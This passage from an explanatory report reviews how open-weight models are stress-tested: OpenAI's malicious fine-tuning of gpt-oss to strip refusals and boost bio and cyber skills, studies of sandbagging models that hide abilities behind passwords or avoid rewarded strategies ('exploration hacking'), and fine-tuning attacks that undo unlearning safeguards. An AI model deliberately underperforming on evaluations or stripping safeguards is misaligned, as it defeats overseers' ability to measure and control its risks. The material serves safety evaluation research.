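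The gain from a better scaffold may also come from spending more on computing. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on a set of interactive puzzles also used more tokens. The extra tokens may have caused the higher scores, or agents that got further may simply have had more left to do. This matters when a developer decides which threat actors its margin should cover, because anyone who downloads a scaffold benefits from its design, but each attacker has to pay for the extra tokens.

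## OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for misuse before its release

In 2025, before releasing the open-weight language models gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI trained the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. It then tested how dangerous the model had become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

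OpenAI needed to test more than the version of gpt-oss it planned to release. It had trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and had kept some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics out of their training data. But malicious actors can fine-tune open-weight models, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release. OpenAI's released models score about zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because they always refuse, so those scores don't show how the models would perform if someone trained them to stop refusing.

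The same reasoning applies to every open-weight release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer has to consider all the versions that others could make from its weights, and ordinary tests set only a lower bound on what the most dangerous one could do. The framework therefore treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release.

OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b up to "High" capability as defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The policy commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models, but OpenAI cannot apply some of them, such as account bans, to an open-weight model.

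### The assumed attacker

OpenAI simulated an attacker who has machine learning skills, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The exercise would have had little point without that limit, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from downloading OpenAI's.

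The budget is far larger than that of nearly every European terrorist plot Zhang cites. In the safety policies he reviewed, the closest match to the expert OpenAI had in mind is Magic's computer science undergraduate, who presumably has less experience.

OpenAI's team had some advantages over even this attacker. It trained with the internal software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and in one experiment it used solutions written by an unreleased model. It also had disadvantages, most obviously less time. When outside reviewers suggested improvements, OpenAI considered only those it could make within 14 business days, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights can work on them for years.

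### Removing refusals, then adding skills

Both stages of training relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In the first stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a helpful-only version. OpenAI had already made such versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

In the second stage, OpenAI trained the model further in either biology or cybersecurity. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser and practised on data from human experts and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, it practised on hacking challenges with access to a command line and a browser.

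Training the model in two stages makes the results easier to interpret. If the helpful-only version does nearly as well as the fully trained one, an attacker needs only the first stage, which presumably takes much less money and specialised data than the second. The comparison also separates failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for the framework's third category, AI that speeds up AI research. The model's ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks, so Wallace and colleagues expected more fine-tuning to add little. On the relevant tests, the released and helpful-only versions were clearly below the High level.

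### The biology results

OpenAI relied on four main biology benchmarks and compared the model's scores with those of people with doctorates in a relevant field. An "80th percentile" expert scored higher than about four-fifths of that group.

| Benchmark | Task | Expert score | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix an error in a published laboratory protocol | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both |
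| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Versions without refusals seemed able to handle all five stages |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions about obscure or hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below |

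The human scores are less reliable than they look. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of the experts, while OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model card. The TroubleshootingBench figure comes from 12 people, so it depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best of them. On the tacit knowledge questions, whether the model beats the experts depends on which expert score one uses.

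The comparison with o3, a closed OpenAI model released earlier in 2025, doesn't depend on these baselines. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on average, so OpenAI concluded that it must be below High too. Using an existing model as a yardstick is sensible, but there was little room for error. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to the threshold and noted that it had beaten the experts on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to fix protocols. OpenAI's judgement about o3, and therefore about gpt-oss, seems to have depended heavily on o3's weakness at this task.

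OpenAI's tests also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Most of the tasks were harmless proxies for steps that might delay an attacker, and all of them were questions with written answers. Laboratory trials with novices, which a later section covers, come closer to the real task. The model cannot process images, which limits its use in laboratory work that involves interpreting how a culture or gel looks.

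According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. OpenAI simulated an attacker who had a seven-figure budget and could collect expert data, but someone who took only those two steps would get most of the gain. OpenAI's profile therefore overstated the resources an attacker would need to make gpt-oss more dangerous. The profile was still appropriate for the test, because the purpose was to find how dangerous the model could become in the worst case.

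The small gain from the specialised training is harder to interpret, because the model may have had little untapped ability, or the training data may have been too limited to bring it out. The next section covers whether fine-tuning reliably uncovers abilities that a model already has.

### How the model compared with open-weight rivals

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers something they could not already download. It first compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for the purpose. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, ran an outside assessment that included benchmarks, longer biological design tasks and manual red-teaming. It found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed DeepSeek's model but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

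Two more open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss itself and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. No open-weight model consistently scored highest, although gpt-oss did on some tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

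The comparison was uneven because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models. On the long questions about biological threats, it used jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals, to make the rivals answer. It did not let them browse the web, while the gpt-oss versions and o3 could. SecureBio did give DeepSeek's model a browser, but OpenAI thought the software connecting the two made the result less certain.

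This unevenness weakens some conclusions more than others. If a rival without fine-tuning or a browser matches a gpt-oss that has both, the rival is probably at least as capable, and gpt-oss adds little. Wallace and colleagues make this argument. But where gpt-oss came out ahead, its lead may come from the extra help it received, so OpenAI may have overstated how much its release added to what attackers could already get.

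### The cyber results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges, including all those at high-school and college level, and kept the professional-level challenges for the test. They blocked the model from websites with published solutions and saw no cheating.

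Training hardly helped. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In the model card, OpenAI reports a gap to o3 of three percentage points on these challenges and calls the two models comparable. Wallace and colleagues place every version of gpt-oss level with o3 or below it on all their cyber tests. Both descriptions are reasonable, because some of the results are uncertain by several points. The conclusion about absolute capability doesn't depend on which model scored higher, since OpenAI considered o3 to be well below High capability in cybersecurity.

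Removing refusals and letting the model browse, the two changes that had helped most in biology, helped little in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss had never refused during these tests. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice failed to fix these problems, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to carry out tasks with tools.

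OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points, and neither would have brought the model up to o3's level.

OpenAI's hardest cyber tests took place on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. There were five scenarios, four light and one of medium difficulty. OpenAI tested each under three conditions:

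- The model received the goal and a login key.
- The model also received a rough plan of the attack.
- The model received part of the code for a solution.

The second and third conditions make the task easier, which NIST counts as compensation. They resemble NIST's suggestion to find the lowest level of access at which a red team succeeds, but they vary knowledge instead of access. A model that fails alone but succeeds with a rough plan could be useful to a hacker who can write that plan.

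Without help, every model scored 0%. The two published accounts disagree about whether any model succeeded when given a plan. Wallace and colleagues write that the models failed "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, none of them solved a scenario even with hints. Success with hints would suggest that the model mainly lacked a good plan, while failure would suggest that it also couldn't carry one out.

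A score of zero is reassuring about attackers who would rely entirely on the model, especially when most of the scenarios are light. But it can't show whether fine-tuning helped, because a model could improve substantially and still solve nothing. It also doesn't rule out occasional success. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, and a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 about 21% of the time.

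### Repeated attempts

Real attackers can try again after failing. Testers allow for this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a 5% chance per try, 12 tries give a 46% chance of at least one success, and 59 tries give 95%.

OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 runs succeeds. A model that succeeds only occasionally can still score high on this measure. If it solved a challenge in two of its 16 runs, its pass@12 for that challenge would be 95%. A reader who took pass@12 for the model's success rate on a single try would overestimate its reliability.

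The simple formula is too optimistic when applied to a whole set of challenges. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per try on half the challenges and no chance on the others. Its average success rate is 5% per try, but 59 tries would solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, and further tries could never raise the total above 50%. Attempts at a single challenge can also fail for the same reason each time, for instance because the model keeps misunderstanding how the target works.

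Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by adding a second number, α, to the formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the tries are independent. A smaller α means each new try adds less. With a hypothetical α of 0.5, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per try would need 3,481 tries to match 59 independent ones.

Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their data and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They call the estimate naive, and the exact number is not very reliable. It probably extrapolates well beyond the number of runs they had, and elsewhere they write that even reaching 50% would take hundreds of tries. The estimate is better evidence that the model would need far more tries than the dozen OpenAI normally allowed.

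NIST's contrast between an attacker's own machine and a closely watched remote target suggests that whether an attacker could make hundreds of attempts depends on the target. For someone looking for flaws in a local copy of open-source software, the main cost is computing. If each run cost $5, a hypothetical price, 367 runs would cost $1,835, less than 0.2% of a seven-figure budget.

On a live network, the main drawback of repeated attempts is the risk of detection. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, the attacker would have about a 55% chance of making 59 attempts unnoticed, but only about a 2.5% chance of making 367. Wallace and colleagues likewise expected the need for so many attempts to deter attackers who had to stay hidden.

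As with the repeated submissions that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, a high pass@k is less worrying when the attacker can't tell which attempt succeeded. A biologist with 367 different answers to a question about a failed experiment may need weeks in the laboratory to test each one.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from an earlier malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. They could also question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

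METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but its own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The review improved the experiment. OpenAI followed METR's advice to add training data that resembled ProtocolQA, report refusals separately from other failures and show how scores changed with more attempts. OpenAI also reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, after an earlier version had inflated their scores. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented.

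It counts the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability, as only partly addressed, which probably explains the difference between eight and nine. OpenAI answered that it makes a "holistic" decision based on test results, threat models and safeguards, among other things. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had set them.

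Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's main conclusion. They can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, and below experts on some tests, but they don't know how much better it would have had to be to count as High.

METR's review did not cover attackers with more money than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could download those weights without paying for any of the training, so an attacker's own budget is a poor limit on what they can use. To cover this case, a developer would have to ask what the richest person or company likely to modify and publish the model could do with it, even if they mean no harm.

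METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post. According to METR, the review did not change its conclusions, but METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. The reference concerned the criteria for High capability, which was the subject METR most wanted more openness about. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its involvement is evidence that the method was sound but little evidence about whether the release was right.

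OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had called urgent. One reviewer wanted it to stop using ProtocolQA in its thresholds, because the benchmark covers the risks of protocol troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the benchmark because it provided a signal that the other tests lacked. Another recommendation was to have the model generate several answers and pick the best one in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part of the cyber work and expected little benefit from extending it to every evaluation.

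The third was to test a combination of models. An attacker could use a strong closed model for most of a project and turn to an open-weight model only when the closed one refused. The open-weight model could then be valuable to the attacker even if it were weaker on every test. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its harmless proxy questions, so the comparison would not reveal much. If so, those proxies are unsuitable for measuring this risk. OpenAI's comparison with o3 does not account for it.

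### Whether OpenAI underestimated the model

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several reasons they may not have reached the model's best performance. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. For example, it covered cryptography well but contained no real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved hacking agents by having them keep better track of their work and delegate parts of it. Starace's results on scaffolds are another reason for caution.

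The most serious limit in biology may be that OpenAI had removed information from the data before training. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its knowledge better, but it is a poor way to teach a model many new facts. An attacker who collected documents like those OpenAI had removed, and trained the model on them, might gain more than OpenAI's team did.

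Fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists others, such as editing a model's weights directly or merging it with another model. OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning because it considered that the most suitable method. The choice was reasonable for a team with limited time, but an attacker who found a single better method could get further than OpenAI did.

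These limits weaken the cyber conclusion less than the biology conclusion. In cybersecurity, several kinds of extra effort produced little or no gain, the remaining failures were general, and o3 was well below the High threshold, so OpenAI would be wrong only if it had missed a large improvement. In biology, o3 was close to the threshold, and a moderate improvement from better data could have made a difference. OpenAI's result is good evidence that a well-funded team could not quickly make gpt-oss-120b much more dangerous than o3, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with several more months and better biological data.

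### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI judged that the fine-tuned model was below High capability, which is a claim about absolute risk, the danger the model poses in itself. It also judged that the model added little to what attackers could already download, which is a claim about marginal risk. Either judgment could be right and the other wrong, because a very dangerous model adds little if an equally dangerous one is already available, and a fairly weak model can add a lot if all the others are weaker.

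A judgement of how much a model's release adds to what is already available can change even if the model doesn't. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss was generally ahead of DeepSeek's model, but by the end of OpenAI's testing, new models from Qwen and Kimi had caught up with it. Releasing gpt-oss now seemed to add less, although its biological capabilities had not changed.

Relying on marginal risk alone can also let danger build up gradually. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 60, and the best open-weight model scores 40. If five developers in turn each release a model four points better than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, but the fifth model reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

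In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers wrote that their results had contributed to the company's decision to release the model. In its later version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead concluded that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. This claim about marginal harm is narrower than saying the model is safe, and the paper's comparisons with other open-weight models support it fairly well, at least for August 2025.

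### What outsiders have done since the release

It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI has fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to beat OpenAI's scores. An exact comparison would be difficult because some of OpenAI's tests, including the tacit knowledge questions, are unpublished. A criminal group that succeeded would also have no reason to announce it.

There is evidence that outsiders can carry out the first stage, at least on the smaller model. *Bait* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful reinforcement learning, gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b refuses to help with a cyberattack before such training but doesn't refuse afterwards. The example concerns the model's willingness to help and doesn't show that it became better at hacking.

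Other researchers have worked on the second stage with different open-weight models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned written solutions to hacking challenges into simulated records of an agent solving them, then trained models on these. It claims to close the gap between open and proprietary models. Scores in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) suggest that the result depends on the difficulty of the challenges. The largest *Cyber-Zero* model solved 82.4% of a set at high-school level but only 17.5% of a set from professional competitions. A model less than half its size solved 20% of the professional set, so making the model larger did not help there.

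*CTF-Dojo* reports that Qwen3 models of three sizes improved after training on only 486 successful solutions, which were collected from two other open-weight models. OpenAI, by contrast, gained nothing from training gpt-oss on successful solutions, possibly because gpt-oss had already learned more about working with tools, which left less for such training to add. If so, OpenAI's result may not apply to other open-weight models, and their developers would have to run the experiment themselves.

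For gpt-oss, the result from *Bait* is probably the more worrying one for biology, because most of the improvement OpenAI found there came from removing refusals and adding a browser. If outsiders can remove refusals from the larger model too, they can probably reproduce most of that improvement without OpenAI's specialised data or training software.

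## Whether fine-tuning uncovers abilities that other testing misses

A small gain from fine-tuning, like the one from OpenAI's specialised biology training, is hard to interpret because nobody knows the model's true ability. Some researchers have therefore given a model a known ability, hidden it, and checked which testing methods recover it.

Their experiments are also about sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might hold back to look safe, a dishonest developer might train it to fool outside testers, or a clumsy attempt to remove a dangerous skill might only hide it.

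### Hiding an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well at a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with the models' score when given the password.

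The most effective method tested was fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are worked examples of good answers. On coding and mathematics problems, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from a previous version of Claude. The need for good demonstrations also limits what fine-tuning access can do for a red team that has no subject expert to write them.

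Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's answers. It recovered most of the hidden skill at coding and at explaining mistakes in code. It did worse at mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. One of the methods used 640 attempts per training round. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in a round that size, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 would have only about a 6% chance.

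Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden these skills by fine-tuning finished models, which may have made them easy to recover. In a small experiment with simple functions, they also trained models from scratch with the password in place. Unlocking the skills in those models took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small.

### A contest between model builders and testers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest in which the testers, unlike Greenblatt's team, did not know which models were hiding abilities. One group built five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

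Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were 70-billion-parameter Llama models trained to imitate one with eight billion parameters. Cedar held back on most tasks unless it received a password. Oak held back only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three did not sandbag, but the builders gave two of them odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The third was a copy of the smaller Llama, padded to look like a larger model.

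In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the five models' internal activity. They judged only one model correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every honest model, and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

Prompting misled the testers most. They tried 16 sets of instructions besides the usual worked examples, and even Bible verses sometimes raised an honest model's score. Cedar gained less from prompting than the small Llama it was imitating, so a large gain did not indicate sandbagging. Measurements of internal activity pointed to Cedar, but the double negatives caused false alarms in other models, and the testers didn't trust the method.

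For the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration brought out Cedar's full ability, and the testers confidently identified it. They still judged only two models correctly, partly because they ran out of time before they could train Oak on a hacking challenge. When Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they think would have persuaded the testers.

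The final score of two out of five therefore understates how well fine-tuning worked. Training on a demonstration of the task recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. It was less reliable for distinguishing them from honest models, because it also raised some honest models' scores, including one by ten points on difficult science questions. A red team that wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the recovered score but doesn't need to know why the original score was low.

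When the testers trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, none of the test scores improved and most fell. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities this way, but often with training material much closer to the test. A helpful-only model, which never refuses, may still be underperforming, which is a good reason to also train it on the task itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

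The contest involved ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of testers. Those numbers are too small to estimate how often any method would work.

### The conditions for fine-tuning to work

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives two main conditions under which fine-tuning should remove sandbagging. A model that would underperform in the test must also underperform on the training tasks, and the training signal must penalise it for doing so.

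The results for Cedar and Oak show that the choice of training tasks matters. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the hacking challenges, because it had been holding back on both. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking score, because it had not been holding back on those tasks.

Splitting tasks at random between training and testing doesn't guarantee the first condition. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who uses five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags only on a task about colluding with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the sandbagging. Even using the same questions for both may not be enough, because a model that recognises its own writing could imitate a human's demonstration during training, then underperform again when it writes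 its own answer.

The second condition fails when the people providing the training signal are worse at the task than the model. Their demonstrations then teach it to imitate their poorer performance, much as the weaker model's examples did in Greenblatt's experiments. Reinforcement learning requires graders to recognise a good answer, which is difficult if the model uses methods no human would think of.

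Training also needs the model to sometimes produce behavior worth rewarding. Redwood Research describes "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids promising strategies so that training can't reward them. This would look like the mathematics result, where the locked model almost never found a correct solution. A human overseer could tell the model which strategy to try, or write out the missing steps as a demonstration.

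Redwood Research expects that removing sandbagging usually won't take many examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule for a model to learn. The planted-ability experiments fit that expectation, but every model in them had been deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think that if a model reasoned its way to sandbagging, its written reasoning might reveal this, or the model might adapt to the testers' efforts.

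A developer could check its own red team by hiding a harmless skill in a copy of the model and asking the team to recover it with the methods planned for the real test. A dangerous skill might be harder to bring out than the harmless one, though. The developer could also check the team on an older model that criminals have misused.

### Modifying the model instead of finding new prompts

The public can keep searching for prompts that get past a safeguard long after a red team has finished. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether modifying a model could help predict how well it would resist prompts the testers had never tried. If so, extra access can partly make up for a red team's failure to find the prompts that attackers later discover.

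The researchers started with a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case knowledge of biology related to weapons. They kept eight snapshots from each method and added one published model, making 65 models. They then attacked every model with five prompting methods and six tampering methods, which change a model's weights or internal activity.

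The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly by the original model and by the best snapshot from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompting attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
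| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning brought back nearly all of the knowledge that representation rerouting seemed to have removed when tested only with prompts. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting attack.

Those prompting attacks were already public, so a stricter test used private ones from AISI that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attacks on 60 of the 65 models. This is the most direct evidence that a team with access to a model's weights can put an upper limit on what other people's prompts will achieve. But the private attacks did better on the other five models, and the 65 were not independent cases, because snapshots from the same method probably share its weaknesses.

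An upper limit can also be a poor prediction of what ordinary users will achieve. For representation rerouting, tampering reached 66%, while the best prompt reached only 28%. The kinds of tampering that best tracked the success of prompts were mostly gentler, such as deleting less important weights or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. These two also tracked the success of AISI's private attacks, though less closely. Adding tampering results to prompting results only modestly improved predictions of a model's worst case, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

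Red teams should fine-tune a model on relevant material to find out the worst it could do, but gentler changes may be more useful for comparing how well several models would resist prompts.

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to show the most a model can do. The original Llama in the table had no hidden knowledge to recover, and the best prompt beat every form of tampering on it. The prompts may have had an advantage, because Che and colleagues developed them on questions from the same test, while the fine-tuning used biology papers.

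Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but with nine models they could not establish a reliable correlation between the two methods' results. All the models in both experiments were derived from the same small Llama model, so the results may not carry over to larger or newer ones.

Later work found weaknesses that a red team could miss by relying on fine-tuning alone. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning against two simpler attacks that involve no training. Success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of how well an open-weight model withstands tampering.

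### How much fine-tuning is enough

Che and colleagues needed very little fine-tuning. They used at most 128 examples and 16 steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

Tamper Attack Resistance withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but models trained with it struggled to write fluently, so they had lost much more than dangerous knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, had called it the first to withstand rigorous red-teaming. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warned against relying too heavily on such safeguards.

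The result of a fine-tuning test can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced a safeguard called RepNoise. In the paper's tests, RepNoise survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another, at the same training settings.

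*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer safeguard, BECON, using three seeds. After 20 passes through the data, the models had these scores for harmful behaviour, where lower is better:

| Safeguard | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

A red team that ran only the first seed would have preferred RepNoise, which did worse on the other two seeds. An attacker can also rerun the training with new seeds and keep the most harmful model. A red team simulating that attacker should therefore report each safeguard's worst result as well as its average.

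Testing a model that never learned the dangerous material requires much longer fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

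O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers related to such threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The researchers found no comparable study that had fine-tuned for longer.

The attack was still cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour. The fine-tuning text was also less than 0.1% as long as the original training text. A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, but the result gives little evidence of what an attacker could do with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

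An attacker may not need the model to memorise the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, blocked this by making models worse at using such passages. But none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Supplied passages add less danger than these results suggest, because someone who can find the right passage may not need a model's help to use it.

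The strength of safeguards is hard to compare when researchers test each one with a different amount and kind of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defences and standard tests in one toolkit to make comparison easier.

### Revealing an old skill or teaching a new one

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by giving a model a skill it lacked. The contest between builders and testers included noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most of the models won or drew nearly every time because they could repeat the moves, so their scores don't show how well they could play before training.

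Oak's result is harder to interpret. Training raised its hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so at least 20 points came from something other than ending the sandbagging. The demonstration may have taught Oak how to approach such challenges. It may also have repaired damage the builders caused when making Oak, since even when unlocked, Oak scored eight points below the original Llama on a set of reasoning questions.

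Redwood Research describes a trade-off in choosing the training tasks. Tasks that resemble the test may teach the model the skill, while different tasks may fail to correct a model that sandbags only on the test. Taylor's testers tried to limit the teaching by using only one demonstration, and they checked how much the same training helped a model they knew to be honest. The honest model gained ten points on some reasoning questions, so they could not attribute a gain of that size in a suspect model to sandbagging.

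A better check is to train the model on text that cannot teach the skill. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the biology questions. The models protected only by circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, so they must still have had the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve, which suggests that they had little hidden knowledge. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, though, because unrelated training may fail to bring out a hidden skill.

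How much the difference matters depends on the attacker's access. For an open-weight model, the red team should count whatever the model learns from training the attacker could afford. If attackers can only send prompts to a hosted model, they can't use a skill the testers taught it, and counting that skill would overstate the danger. Greenblatt and colleagues define a capability as something a reasonable prompt could bring out, which suits the hosted case. Asking a model to translate like a professional would be reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary would not, because the prompt would then supply the skill.

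## Splitting a long or harmful task into parts

Testers who cannot make a red team or a model stronger can split a long task into steps, score each step separately and use the scores to judge whether the whole task is feasible. Attackers split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, to get help that a model would otherwise refuse. Both practices are called task decomposition, and a red team may need to use both in the same test.

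### Scoring the steps

If an agent completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 10,000 runs to expect one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues later tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

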